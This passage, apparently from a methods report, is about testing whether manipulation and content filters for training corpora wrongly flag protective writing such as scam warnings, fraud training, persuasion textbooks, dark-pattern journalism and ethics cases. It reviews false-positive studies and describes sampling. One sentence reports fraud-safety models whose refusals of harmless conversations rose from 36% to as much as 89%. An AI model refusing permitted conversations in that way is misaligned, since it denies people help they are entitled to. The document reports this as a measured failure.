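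GPT-4 made fewer errors on replies that condemned the claim in strong words such as "fake", "lies" or "misleading", and more on replies that contained terms such as "vaccine", "gene" and "therapy" or polite words such as "please". Among replies to misinformation, it flagged 25% of those with quotation marks and about 10% of those without. The researchers suggest that people quote word for word when the original is especially severe. Both patterns are a problem for protective writing, because a psychology textbook usually describes a tactic in a neutral tone and a fraud-awareness course may quote a scam at length.

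The overall rates also hid differences between the groups being defended. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12.15% of replies defending Jewish people and none of those defending disabled people.

### Film dialogue that only sounds manipulative

Unlike those two studies, *MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is about manipulation, but its dataset consists of two-person dialogues from film scripts rather than writing about manipulation. It defines mental manipulation as using language to influence, alter or control someone's psychological state or perception for the manipulator's benefit.

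Because manipulative dialogue is rare, the researchers first asked GPT-4 to find it. They then checked 1,378 of the flagged dialogues and judged 914 of them not to be manipulative, so only 34% of the flags they checked were correct. This figure measures precision. It can't be used to work out the false-positive rate, which also depends on how many harmless dialogues GPT-4 did not flag.

A later experiment provides enough data to calculate the false-positive rate. Three people labelled each dialogue in the final collection, and all three agreed that 899 dialogues were not manipulative. GPT-4 Turbo flagged 312 of these, a false-positive rate of 34.7%. Two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, flagged 895 (99.6%) and 879 (97.8%). Llama-2-13B also caught 99.7% of the manipulative dialogues in a related test, but any model that flags nearly every dialogue will catch nearly all the manipulative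 ones. GPT-4 Turbo caught 68% in that test, so it missed almost a third of the manipulative dialogues despite its many false positives.

The 34.7% figure is probably too high for ordinary film dialogue, because the collection was built partly by searching for likely manipulation. The researchers trained a second classifier on the 1,378 checked dialogues and used it to pick candidates from those GPT-4 had flagged. They found others by searching for 175 phrases common in manipulative talk.

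The researchers noticed that GPT models tended to flag dialogues containing swearing or other nastiness even when nobody was manipulating anyone. This is a different mistake from confusing a warning with a scam, and a manipulation filter might make both. An angry consumer column about a dishonest airline could trigger the filter by its tone as well as its subject. People also found the task difficult. Agreement between labellers was 0.596, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.93 for the HateCheck sentences.

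### Web pages that report harm

The closest existing work to a test of protective writing in a training corpus is *Towards Safer Pretraining*, a Microsoft paper by Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025). They objected that filters with only two labels, safe and toxic, group socially valuable discussion of harm with harmful text, so they gave each web page one of three labels for each of five kinds of harm. A Safe page has nothing to do with the harm. A Topical page discusses it in a neutral, critical or educational way, and a developer should keep it. A Toxic page promotes the harm or helps people do it.

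Their category of illegal activities comes closest to manipulation. In it, they label cybersecurity awareness material Topical and detailed guides to financial fraud Toxic, which matches the labelling rule's distinction between a scam warning and a scammer's manual. They also label ethical hacking tutorials Topical, and by that standard the contested manual for security consultants would be worth keeping. No category covers emotional manipulation or deceptive selling that breaks no law.

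To make a test set, the researchers took a million random pages from Common Crawl and had GPT-4o pick out every page even remotely connected to one of the harms. In an earlier test, the screening prompt had missed none of about 200 relevant pages. The researchers sampled the roughly 50,000 selected pages by topic to include every kind of harm, then added some unrelated pages, for a final set of 491. Two specialists, each with more than five years' experience, labelled every page independently and then discussed their disagreements. Their agreement was 0.77 on a scale similar to the one above.

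This set was also mined, but that matters less here than it did for the film dialogues because the screening prompt was loose. Its only criterion was whether a page touched on a harm, so the candidates included many pages that a stricter scorer would easily have kept.

The researchers then wrote a second, stricter prompt for GPT-4o, called TTP, to separate Topical pages from Toxic ones. They used it to label millions of pages and trained HarmFormer, a much smaller and cheaper model, on a selection of those labeled pages.

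| Kind of harm | TTP precision | TTP recall | HarmFormer precision | HarmFormer recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Ideological harm | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Sexual content | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Illegal activities | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Toxic, all kinds | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

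Both did well on sexual content, where a page is usually either pornographic or not. They did worse on hate and on ideological harm, which includes misinformation. Mendu and colleagues attribute the weak result for hate and violence to "reporting" pages, which relay a hateful statement or violent incident without justifying it. They found that most of HarmFormer's false positives were also such pages.

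That finding is the most direct evidence that a corpus filter will remove journalism about the thing it targets, but the labelling makes it less certain. The researchers tested TTP on pages labelled by people, but they tested HarmFormer on about 14,000 pages labelled by TTP. Since TTP also misclassifies reporting pages, some of HarmFormer's apparent mistakes may have been correct, and some mistakes that both filters made will not have been counted. TTP's own figures may be too high, because the researchers kept revising the prompt to improve its results on their test set. The prompt's recall also fell from 0.79 to 0.55 with Gemini 2 Flash and to 0.23 with Gemma 2 27B, so a developer who changes the model behind a prompt has to test the filter again.

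The researchers also used TTP to estimate how common each label is, running it on a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. C4 and FineWeb are cleaned-up corpora derived from Common Crawl.

| Source | Toxic, all harms | Topical, all harms | Toxic, illegal activities | Topical, illegal activities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 3.4% | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 6.8% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
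| FineWeb | 3.9% | 10.6% | 0.9% | 2.4% |

In the raw crawl, Toxic pages slightly outnumber Topical ones. Both cleaned corpora have about three Topical pages for every Toxic one, partly because the cleaning removes shopping sites and leaves a larger share of news, health and legal pages. A developer who filters a cleaned corpus will therefore find many more pages that discuss harm than pages that are harmful. The same may be true of manipulation, but these shares can't be used to estimate its prevalence, and any labeling mistakes TTP makes also affect them.

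### Models in 2026

Studies from September 2026 show that some newer models make far fewer of these mistakes, but that models differ widely. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) drew about 1,400 items from seven existing safety tests, roughly half of them harmful, and asked each model whether to flag them. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones. OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of the harmless items but missed 54% of the harmful ones. GPT-5.4 mini had nearly the same false-positive rate as OLMo-2-7B but missed only 19% of the harmful items. SiftNinja's lesson still applies, because two scorers with nearly the same false-positive rate can have recalls of 46% and 81%.

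Most of Hu's models are small and fairly old, so they are poor evidence of what the best models can do. They are closer to what a developer might use to score billions of pages, where a large model would be expensive. Hu also found that the six general-purpose models in the main comparison were overconfident. Rescaling their confidence made it more accurate but left the order of the items unchanged. If a model scores a police warning higher than a real scam, such rescaling cannot let a threshold remove the scam and keep the warning.

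ModerationBench tests much stronger models and allows a comparison between ordinary posts and hard negatives. Majumdar and colleagues gave each model Bluesky's full moderation policy. The false-positive rates below are approximate, calculated from the precision and recall they report. On 1,000 random posts, the rate was about 1.5% for Gemini 3.5 and 3.6% for GPT-5.6. On the hard negatives, 1,000 unflagged posts that resembled moderated ones, it was about 11% for Gemini 3.5 and 18% for GPT-5.6. Neither model flagged any of 1,000 posts from news organisations, universities and other verified accounts. Testing either model only on random or reputable posts would have greatly underestimated its error rate on the hard negatives. However, many of the hard negatives concern nudity or rudeness, and few are likely to be critical writing.

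Rules that spelled out each label's scope and exceptions roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged, compared with a bare list of labels. Examples were less reliable. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the policy with examples of earlier moderation decisions, ten for each label, and ten safe posts. When they chose the most typical posts for each label, the false-positive rate on random posts averaged 13.6% across ten models. It was 17.2% with randomly chosen examples and 28.7% with the moderated posts most similar to the post under review. Some weaker models were especially likely to label harmless posts as rude. Gemini 3.5 was barely affected, with 4 to 23 false positives in each setting.

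This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that worked examples reduced GPT-4's errors. The difference may lie in the examples. Gligorić and colleagues gave the model both harmful uses and harmless mentions. In the contextual setting, the rule-breaking examples resembled the post under review, but the ten safe ones came from organisations' accounts and probably did not. If a prompt contains ten similar posts labelled "rude" and no similar harmless post, the model may be more likely to choose "rude". Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it suggests that a prompt for a manipulation scorer should pair every scam with a comparable warning.

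Developers can also buy or download models made for safety filtering, but the evidence on whether these raise fewer false alarms is mixed. Hu found that four such models raised fewer false alarms on average than the general-purpose models, though one missed 35% of harmful items and another missed 50%. Majumdar and colleagues found the reverse with Llama Guard 4. Using its own list of harms, it flagged 15% of the posts from reputable organisations, while the general-purpose model it was built on, using Bluesky's policy, flagged 2%. The studies used different models and kinds of text, so a developer can't assume that a specialised filter will raise fewer false alarms on protective writing.

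Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, tested whether models apply the rule they are given. They wrote three rules. The first covers offensive wording, with an exception for mild, joking or quoted language unless it is severe, repeated or dominant. The second covers the author's harmful intent and excludes quotation, criticism and reporting. The third covers practical detail that a reader could copy. All four models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, flagged too much under the wording rule, despite its exceptions.

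Zhang and colleagues' results on the other two rules matter more for scam warnings, since a fraud agency that prints a scammer's whole script gives copyable detail without harmful intent. They selected texts whose correct labels differed under the rules on intent and detail, and counted how often a model got both right. GPT-5.2 did so for 17% to 53% of these texts, depending on the dataset. The models often gave the same answer to both questions. The correct labels were derived from GPT-4.1's scores, so errors in those scores could explain some of the disagreement between the models' answers and the labels. When five people labelled 200 of the texts, their majority verdict matched the derived labels 84% of the time for intent and 98% for detail.

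### From short posts to long documents on manipulation

Across all these studies, scorers tend to flag text that repeats, reports or resembles the harm they are meant to detect. This happened with hate speech, misinformation and several other harms, and with both small classifiers and large language models, so it probably happens with manipulation too. The rates from these studies do not apply to critical writing about manipulation, because none of the test sets consists of such writing and, apart from the pages that Mendu and colleagues used, the items are mostly single sentences, posts, prompts or short conversations.

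Longer documents could be easier or harder to score correctly. A model that reads a whole textbook chapter has more evidence of its purpose and may make fewer mistakes, but many scorers do not read whole documents. HarmFormer reads at most 1,024 tokens, perhaps 800 words, so it may miss a warning at the end of a long article. When Mendu and colleagues tried Perspective on web pages, they split each page into 500-character pieces and used the highest piece score as the score for the page.

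That method is more likely to wrongly flag long pages than short ones. Suppose a scorer wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces and a page has 50 pieces, or roughly 4,000 words. If the mistakes were independent, the chance of wrongly flagging the page would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. In practice mistakes cluster in the same pages, so the true figure would usually be lower. A page that quotes several scams would still be much more likely to be wrongly flagged than a short post with the same error rate per piece. A false-positive rate measured on short texts is therefore a poor guide to the rate on long ones, even with the same scorer.

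Minimal edits are also harder to make in long documents. Changing two words can turn a one-sentence warning into a scam, but it can't turn a 30-page chapter on persuasion into a manual for deceiving people. An editor can instead leave a long quotation alone and rewrite the passages around it, for example by replacing an anti-fraud agency's introduction to a scam script with a recommendation to use the script. Pairing the original with the edited version would test whether a scorer takes account of the framing. These pairs can't replace real documents, though, because they would be partly artificial, and the scorer that did well on synthetic questions about weapons failed to improve a real filter.

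The prompt that worked so well for GPT-4 needs changing before it is used to detect manipulation. It told the model that mentioning hateful language does not make a text hateful. A scorer with a similar instruction might keep sales manuals that mention a lie approvingly, along with the scam warnings, and its recall could fall by much more than two or three percentage points. The instruction would have to say that describing or quoting a tactic is harmless but recommending it is not. To test whether the scorer can follow this instruction, the matched positives would have to include manuals that approve of the tactics they mention.

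## Five kinds of writing that belong in the test set

To learn how a filter treats protective writing, a tester can start with five kinds that are easy to find on the web: scam warnings, fraud-awareness training, textbook chapters on persuasion, journalism about deceptive web design, and ethics cases. Each should be its own stratum, a part of the test set with its own error rate, because the five kinds resemble manipulative text in different ways. A scorer that has learned to recognise a police warning by its alarmed tone and hotline number may still misjudge a psychology textbook, which has neither.

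### Scam warnings

Many scam warnings quote a scammer and then contradict the quotation. One consumer alert from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2024) does this almost from start to finish. It lists things that only scammers say, such as orders to act now, to repeat a prepared story to the bank and to trust nobody, and follows each with "That's a scam." A scorer that looks for pressure, secrecy and isolation will find all three within a few lines. CBS News retold the list without quotation marks around the scammers' lines, so "Act now!" opens a paragraph like a command, and only the next sentence identifies it as a scammer's tactic.

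Other warnings describe a scheme at length. One from the FBI is about criminals who pose as staff of its Internet Crime Complaint Center, where Americans report online fraud. The criminals approach people who have already lost money and claim to have recovered it. Much of this warning would look suspicious out of context. It mentions gift cards, cryptocurrency and Telegram, and in it the FBI tells readers to type in a particular web address and asks victims to report account numbers and payment details.

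A careful reader can still tell that the FBI is warning about a scam, because it explains how the scheme works and lists things its staff never do, such as asking for payment to recover lost money. It also advises readers to pause and verify anything that makes them angry or afraid, whereas a scammer wants them to act before they think.

Fake fraud alerts are the manipulative texts most easily confused with warnings. The FTC (2025) describes text messages that claim to come from the fraud department of Amazon or the reader's bank and offer help with a suspicious charge. AARP, an American organisation for older people, tells readers in *Is That a Real Fraud Alert from Your Bank or a Scam?* to ignore the links and phone numbers in such messages and call the number on their bank card. Labellers can use this as a cue, because a genuine warning usually directs readers to a contact they can find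 themselves, while a fake alert supplies its own.

The cue does not always work. The criminals in the FBI's warning also copied the complaint centre's website, with a form for the visitor's name, phone number, type of scam and estimated loss. The clearest difference between that page and the real one is the web address, which a text-only scorer does not receive. A tester should leave such pages out of the set unless the scorer also receives the address.

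Real warnings are easy to find. The FTC keeps an index of its consumer alerts, on subjects from travel deals to fake cheques sent to childcare providers, and the FBI links its announcements to earlier ones on similar scams. Both agencies have a recognisable style, so a tester should add warnings from banks, consumer groups and police forces in other countries, such as the Taiwanese force whose post about job scams Meta removed.

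### Fraud-awareness training

Training material imitates the scam more closely than a warning does, because learners need practice in recognising it. KeepUp Academy's *Bank account verification text scams* (2025), a page on a small training site, contains a complete fake Chase Bank text, with an alert about a suspicious purchase of $1,247.99, a request to reply YES or NO, and a number to call immediately. Only the heading, "What it may look like", and the surrounding advice show that the example is there to teach people to avoid the scam.

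The page describes how criminals can drain a bank account and then invites readers to open a members' library and get a free guide, so it is structured like a sales pitch based on fear. It is still protective under the labelling rule, because the danger is real and the site makes its offer openly.

Some lessons withhold the warning on purpose. Google's online phishing quiz shows learners a series of emails, some genuine and some fake, and explains each one only after they have answered. A crawler that saved only the first screen would collect a phishing email without the explanation. Employers who test their staff with simulated phishing emails leave out the warning because it would spoil the test. If one of those emails reached the web on its own, it would read just like a real attack, and a labeller would have to call it manipulative. Such an email belongs in the stratum only if the text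 given to the scorer includes some of the lesson.

Other training material contains no lure. The FTC's *How To Avoid a Scam* (2022), a printed hand-out, consists mostly of short commands to the reader, for example to resist pressure to act immediately and to talk to someone they trust before doing anything else. A scorer that treats a string of commands as a sign of manipulation could remove the hand-out, even though the commands come from the teacher and the hand-out quotes no scammer.

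The best cues that a document is training material are notes that explain what is wrong with a lure, answers to a quiz, and instructions for people who have already clicked. The closest manipulative documents are collections of phishing templates for criminals. These may contain the same emails, but their notes explain how to make a lure more convincing or get it past a spam filter, while a trainer's notes explain how to spot it. Meta's fraud policy makes a similar distinction, exempting educational posts only if they neither reveal sensitive information nor promote fraud.

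Cybersecurity agencies and university computing departments publish a lot of this material. Cornell University's Phish Bowl, for example, posts copies of fraudulent emails sent to people at the university. Such collections are especially useful because most of the text on each page comes from a real criminal.

### Persuasion textbooks

Textbook chapters on persuasion often explain techniques without depicting a scammer or condemning anyone. OpenStax's *Psychology 2e* (2020), a free introductory textbook, neutrally explains the foot-in-the-door technique, in which a persuader obtains a small favour before asking for a larger one. It illustrates this with a 1966 experiment in which people who had agreed to a small request, such as signing a petition, became more willing to put a large sign in their yard.

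This neutrality is likely to cause mistakes. The chapter names a technique for getting people to agree to things, explains why it works and offers evidence that it does. A language model prompted to flag texts that teach manipulation could reasonably flag this one.

Some textbook authors write to help the targets of persuasion. Robert Levine's *Persuasion: So Easily Fooled*, a chapter in the free Noba psychology textbook series, covers the methods of salespeople and con artists and then discusses how to resist them. A tester should include chapters with and without such advice and record which is which, because a filter might keep one kind and remove the other.

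The cues in a neutral chapter are mostly academic. The author defines terms, cites experiments, explains when an effect fails to appear and sets review questions. None of these proves that the text is protective, because the same experiments can appear in a sales manual.

Robert Cialdini's *Influence* (1984) shows how close the two kinds of writing can be. It explains why people comply with requests, using many examples from sales, and tells readers how to say no. Marketers have condensed the book into many lists of principles, usually without the advice on refusing. Even those lists are not necessarily manipulative. A shop that displays honest customer reviews uses one of Cialdini's principles without deceiving anybody. A matched positive for a textbook chapter has to recommend something manipulative, such as inventing the reviews. Testers will therefore have to discard many marketing pages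 that cover the right subject but recommend only honest persuasion.

OpenStax and Noba both publish their books free online, and other sites often copy them. The chapters run to thousands of words, and length can affect how often a scorer flags a text. If a scorer has a higher error rate on textbooks than on short warnings, the cause may be the textbooks' length rather than their neutral tone.

### Investigative journalism on dark patterns

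Dark patterns are interface designs that trick or pressure people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a subscription that takes one click to start and a dozen to cancel. In 2019 ProPublica published *Here's How TurboTax Just Tricked You Into Paying to File Your Taxes*. The reporters invented a house cleaner who earned $29,000 a year, followed the software's offer of free filing, and were asked to pay $119.99. They go through the screens and explain how each one leads people away from the free version.

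Journalism of this kind reproduces the wording of buttons, timers and pop-up messages, often without the introduction that a journalist would normally give a quotation. The appendix to *Bringing Dark Patterns to Light*, a 2022 FTC staff report, similarly lists common tactics with sample wording, such as false claims that an item has almost sold out. A scorer that processes the appendix one line at a time will encounter many sentences that a dishonest shop could use unchanged.

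The amount of manipulative wording in an article's text also depends on how the newsroom presents the screens. If it shows them as pictures, a text scorer may receive only the journalists' commentary. The scorer also receives the manipulative wording if the journalists type it out or describe each picture for blind readers. A tester should check the extracted text before counting an article as a hard case.

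Careful readers can recognise an investigation more reliably by its method than by its tone. The journalists name the company, describe how they investigated it, include its response and often quote a lawyer or a designer. A headline that tells readers a company has tricked them is meant to make them angry, and the film-dialogue study found that GPT models tended to mistake nastiness for manipulation. Regulators write about the same designs more calmly, so the stratum needs writing by both journalists and regulators.

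An article for web designers may show the same screens and explain the same psychology as an investigation, but recommend the design because it increases sales. Some promoters also imitate investigations. *Beyond Risk Cues* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a YouTube video titled "Is Bitconnect a scam?" The uploader reports on a personal investment in BitConnect, a cryptocurrency scheme that promised daily profits, and the description invites viewers to join through the uploader's link. GPT-6.1-sol and Qwen3-VL-235B classified the video as scam awareness, while Claude Opus 5.5 correctly identified it as a scam. A filter that keeps everything with a sceptical title would also keep promotions like this one, so the stratum's matched positives should include some of them.

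ProPublica and The Markup have published many investigations of technology companies. The Norwegian Consumer Council's *Deceived by Design* (2018), a useful example from outside the United States, describes how large technology companies steer users towards sharing their data.

### Ethics cases

Writers of ethics cases often have a reason not to say who was right. Shannon Vallor's *An Introduction to Data Ethics* (2018), a free teaching module from Santa Clara University, describes an experiment in which Facebook altered the news feeds of almost 700,000 people to find out whether happier or sadder posts would affect their mood. Vallor then sets questions for students. Readers can guess that she has doubts about the experiment, but the students have to work out for themselves what was wrong with it.

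Business school cases often take the point of view of the person considering the manipulation. The reader learns about a manager's sales target, the money a misleading design would bring in, and a colleague's assurance that every competitor does the same. A case with an obvious answer teaches students very little, so a good author makes these excuses persuasive. The result can be a page of well-written arguments for deceiving customers, with no rebuttal.

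A careful reader will notice that the author describes a dilemma and acknowledges that the people who might suffer have interests of their own. The strongest cue is usually the list of discussion questions at the end. A scorer that processes only the first part of a document, as HarmFormer does with long web pages, may miss it. Testers should record where the questions start so they can check whether the scorer processed them.

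Businesses also use the term "case study" for a kind of advertisement, and these advertisements are the documents most easily confused with ethics cases. A marketing agency might describe how a client added a false countdown clock and doubled its sales. An ethics teacher would tell nearly the same story about the same manager, but the agency presents the clock as a success, mentions customers only as a percentage, and invites the reader to hire the agency.

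Santa Clara's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics and the University of Texas's Ethics Unwrapped project both publish free cases. But business schools sell many of theirs, so a web crawl will contain relatively few of the long cases that develop the manager's reasoning most fully. A filter's error rate on free cases may not apply to a developer who also licenses books and teaching materials.

### What scam-detection datasets use as harmless text

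Researchers have built many datasets for testing scam detectors, and a tester might hope to borrow the harmless examples in them. *ScamFerret* (Nakano, Koide and Chiba, 2025) and *ReDence* (2026) describe systems that judge websites. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (Adnan, Manjunath and Khare, 2026), *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* (Kim, Gim and colleagues, 2026) and *AI-in-the-Loop* (2025) deal with conversations. Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues collected messages, screenshots and posts for *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (2026).

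| Source | Harmless examples |
|---|---|
| Nakano and colleagues | 1,200 websites of legitimate businesses |
| *ReDence* | 1,500 legitimate websites in the test set, matched to the scams by product or service |
| Adnan and colleagues | 135 ordinary dialogues and 15 written to resemble scams |
| Kim and colleagues | Financial consultations, everyday dialogue and simulated calls from real police |
| *AI-in-the-Loop* | Synthetic phone calls without a scam |
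| Topcuoglu and colleagues | 645 items labelled clean, many of them messages that volunteers had received |

None of these datasets has a separate class for warnings or other writing about scams, so a detector can score very well on them without having to distinguish a scam from a description of one. The omission is reasonable for their purpose, because someone who installs a scam detector mainly needs it to let through real shops, banks and relatives.

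The best version of Nakano and colleagues' detector wrongly flagged 18 of the 1,200 legitimate sites, or 1.5%. Fifteen of the 18 contained enticing phrases such as "free shipping", so the detector had trouble with honest sales talk. The dataset excludes the 100,000 most popular web domains as obviously legitimate. That group probably includes many of the large news sites and government agencies that publish warnings.

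Adnan and colleagues looked more deliberately for false alarms by writing 76 harmless conversations that begin as a scam might, with a wrong number, a bank alert or a relative who needs money. Their system flagged 5 of them (6.6%), compared with 4 of the 150 conversations in the main set (2.7%). The samples are small enough for chance to explain the difference. More importantly, the 76 conversations only resemble scams, whereas a warning or a training course describes a real scam in order to expose it.

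Kim and colleagues included simulated calls from genuine police officers because scammers often impersonate the police. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrongly flagged 351 of the 1,426 harmless conversations in their test, about 25%. GPT-4o flagged 38, and two smaller models trained on similar data flagged 4 each. Training on suitable harmless examples evidently helps, but those two models had learned to recognise genuine calls and everyday talk, and the test doesn't show how they would treat an article about police impersonators. The researchers also had police manuals and court precedents that discuss crime in detail, but used them for other tasks.

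Topcuoglu and colleagues' dataset would be misleading for this purpose. They took 1,270 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether something is a scam. A post typically contains the user's description and a screenshot of the suspicious message, and the researchers combined the text of both. They labelled 716 of the posts as scams. That label is right for the message and suits a tool that answers the user's question. But most of those users were asking for help, and the labelling rule for a training corpus would keep their posts. A manipulation scorer trained on these labels would learn to remove people's questions about scams.

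*Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X* (2026) used a language model to classify posts on the social media platform X as not about scams, possible scams or certain scams. The middle category includes warnings, victims' reports and scam education, along with posts too ambiguous to judge. This scale works for counting clear scams, but a developer who used it for filtering could not set a threshold that removed the doubtful scams and kept the warnings.

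### One dataset that does include warnings

The exception is MechScam, the dataset of YouTube videos that Wang and colleagues introduced with the BitConnect example. It contains 2,184 scam videos and 4,430 others, 294 of which warn about, investigate or expose scams. The videos came from two existing collections, one of them described in *Beyond Metadata* (2025). Wang and colleagues relabelled every video and switched 124 between scam and non-scam, mostly to separate warnings and investigations from the schemes they describe. Ninety of these changes were among 1,722 videos that the second collection had listed as scams, so testers should not assume that everything in a scam archive is a usable matched positive.

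The choice of harmless examples can greatly affect the measured false-positive rate. The researchers marked 543 of the 888 non-scam videos in the test set as hard negatives because they contained something that could suggest a scam, such as a promised reward linked to a payment. GPT-6.1-sol wrongly flagged 12.6% of all the non-scam videos and 20.6% of the hard negatives. Both percentages come to about 112 videos, so practically all its false alarms were among the hard negatives. The same calculation gives almost the same result for the other five large models. Testing on only the remaining 345 non-scam videos would have produced a false-positive rate close to zero for all six.

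Most of these models did much better on warnings. The researchers also asked them to sort the videos into twelve categories, including scam awareness and investigation, where five of the six large models had F1 scores between 88.7 and 92.2 out of 100. The sixth, Qwen3-VL-235B, scored 60.6. GPT-6.1-sol had the highest score on warnings but also the highest false-positive rate on hard negatives. ScamCourt, a much smaller system that Wang and colleagues trained on the dataset, wrongly flagged only about 5% of the hard negatives but scored about 86 on warnings. Performance on advertisements and prize draws that look like scams therefore doesn't reliably predict performance on warnings, so it makes sense to measure them separately.

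These scores are encouraging, but they don't measure the false-positive rate for warnings. Mistaking a warning for financial news lowers a model's F1 score, although a filter would still keep the video. The test set also contains only about 59 warnings, assuming they make up the same share of it as of the whole dataset. Listing scam awareness as a category gives the model a cue that such videos exist, which a prompt asking only for a manipulation score might not do. A video about cryptocurrency fraud also differs from a textbook or an ethics case in most ways that matter here.

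Even ordinary harmless examples are much better than none. *Rethinking Fraud Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes language models that try to refuse fraudulent requests. Adding information in the form of a graph helped the models resist fraud, but in repeated exchanges it also raised their refusal rate for harmless conversations from 36% to between 84% and 89%. The fraud results alone would have made the change look like an improvement.

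### When to add another stratum

The five kinds do not cover everything people write about manipulation. A tester could add more strata, but each needs its own labelled documents. A further kind of writing deserves a stratum if it meets four conditions.

1. Labellers who apply the labelling rule agree that a typical document is worth keeping, and the document describes, explains or criticises manipulation.
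2. The writing differs from every existing stratum in some way that could affect a score, such as who tells the story, how much of the text is quotation, or whether the author condemns the tactic.
3. Manipulative documents of the same form exist, so that the tester can find matched positives.
4. Enough separate authors or publishers have put such documents on the web to make a reliable error rate possible.

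A small pilot can help with the second condition. If a filter removes 3 of 60 warnings (5%) and 15 of 60 documents of the new kind (25%), a combined rate of 15% would describe neither group. If it removes 3 and 5, the difference could easily be chance, and merging the two groups may be better. The tester should try more than one scorer before merging them, because another scorer might treat them differently. A kind of writing also shouldn't get its own stratum just because one scorer removes a lot of it, since that would bring back the bias of mined test sets.

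Victims' own accounts meet all four conditions. AARP tells the story of a man named Marshall, who answered a stranger's text messages, received a photo of a "cute girl named Isabella" and invested $105,000 at her suggestion. The writer of such an account repeats what the scammer said as it seemed at the time, and may condemn it only at the end, if at all. There are plenty of these accounts. *Understanding Scam Trends and Rail Paths from Reddit Self-Disclosure Narratives* (2026) uses a language model to extract from victims' posts the type of scam, the order of events, and what made the writer realise the truth. A post with that much detail about how a scam works could well receive a high manipulation score.

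These accounts also have matched positives. Marshall lost another $11,000 to a company that promised to recover the money, and the FBI reports that the criminals in its warning made the same promise. Promoters of such services can post testimonials from invented victims, who tell a story much like Marshall's and then thank the firm that recovered their money. A filter should remove the testimonial and keep the real account, although the two may be almost identical until the last paragraph.

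Court judgments in fraud cases meet most of the conditions. Judges describe deceptions in great detail and a flat tone, and many courts publish their decisions. The third condition is hard to meet because hardly anybody writes a manipulative document in the form of a judgment. Scammers send fake court summonses, but these are short demands for money. Without matched positives, a filter could do well on judgments just by recognising legal language. Judgments would still be useful for checking separately that the filter does not remove legal writing.

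Most novels fail the first condition for protective writing, because a novelist can portray a con artist without explaining or criticising what the character does. A developer would still want to keep these novels, and there is some reason to expect a filter to flag them by mistake. *Clio* (2024), which describes a tool for studying how people use the Claude models, found that Anthropic's safety classifiers often flagged harmless conversations about the fighting abilities of monsters in the game Dungeons & Dragons. A tester can put novels and games in a general sample of harmless text and report those results separately from the ones for protective writing.

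Platform rules against fraud fail only the fourth condition. Meta's policy describes dozens of scams, many in phrases that begin with "Offers", such as offers of guaranteed jobs or risk-free investments. A scorer that missed the words "We do not allow" near the top could mistake the page for a list of opportunities. But few companies publish rules in this much detail, so a tester would struggle to find enough examples to calculate a separate error rate.

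## Collecting, pairing and labelling the documents

Once a team has chosen its strata, it should fill them with documents from the corpus that the developer intends to filter, in the form the scorer will receive. A copy from the live website may include a caption or an introduction that the crawler lost. The procedure below builds on the one Mendu and colleagues used for their web pages, adding matched positives, a record of each document's chance of selection, and a sealed part for the final check.

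### Finding candidates

The search for candidates must not depend on the scorer under test, or the set will have the same bias as a mined one. The simplest method is to make a source list of police forces, consumer agencies, newspapers and free textbooks, and pull their pages from the corpus by web address. Most of these pages will be usable, but the search will miss any publisher that nobody thought to list.

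A tester can find more documents by using labels that other researchers have already attached to web pages. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, trained small classifiers to give each page in a corpus of 200 billion tokens one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats, such as tutorial or academic writing. The formats are especially useful because the strata are kinds of writing. When the researchers used an algorithm to group similar pages, the groups followed topic much more closely than format, so a search for pages similar to a textbook chapter on persuasion might return a lot of sales advice. Essential AI's *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) provides 23.6 billion pages with labels including subject, page type and educational level, which a researcher can select with a short database query. Other labels mark pages whose content is incomplete, which would help a tester spot a phishing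 lesson that has lost its explanation. Small models assigned the labels in both collections, so some are wrong. But those models weren't trained to detect manipulation, so their mistakes are less likely to coincide with the scorer's.

A team can also search by wording. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) indexed 46 terabytes of web text so a user can count an exact phrase, or retrieve pages that contain it, within seconds. A search for "move your money to a safe account" should return warnings that quote the line and any scams that use it, which gives the team candidates for both halves of a matched pair. It will miss warnings that describe the scam in other words. A model given a loose prompt like the one Mendu and colleagues used can find some of these, provided the model is unrelated to the scorer.

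The team should record which methods found each document, because the overlap gives a rough estimate of how many documents every method missed. Suppose the source list finds 400 scam warnings in part of a corpus and the phrase search finds 300, of which 120 are also among the 400. The phrase search found 30% of the warnings that the source list found. If it found the same share of all warnings, there are about 1,000, and the two methods together found 580 and missed about 420. The true total is probably higher, since a warning that is easy to find by one method is often easy to find by another.

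### Removing duplicates and drawing the sample

Agencies, newspapers and local police forces republish each other's warnings, and many sites copy free textbooks. If forty copies of one consumer alert entered the set, a filter that handled it correctly would be scored correct forty times. The team should keep one copy and record how many there were. Software can easily find exact copies, and can find near copies by looking for long runs of shared words. Somebody still has to check the matches, because two different warnings may quote the same scam script, and both belong in the set.

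The team then samples within each stratum. It should limit the number of documents from any one publisher, because a filter might learn a large agency's house style. There are plenty of small publishers to choose from, since in Wettig and colleagues' corpus about 18,500 web domains supplied more than 1,000 documents each and 14.7 million supplied fewer. The sample should also include both short and long documents, because many scorers cut long ones into pieces. The documents should come from different years, because scams change.

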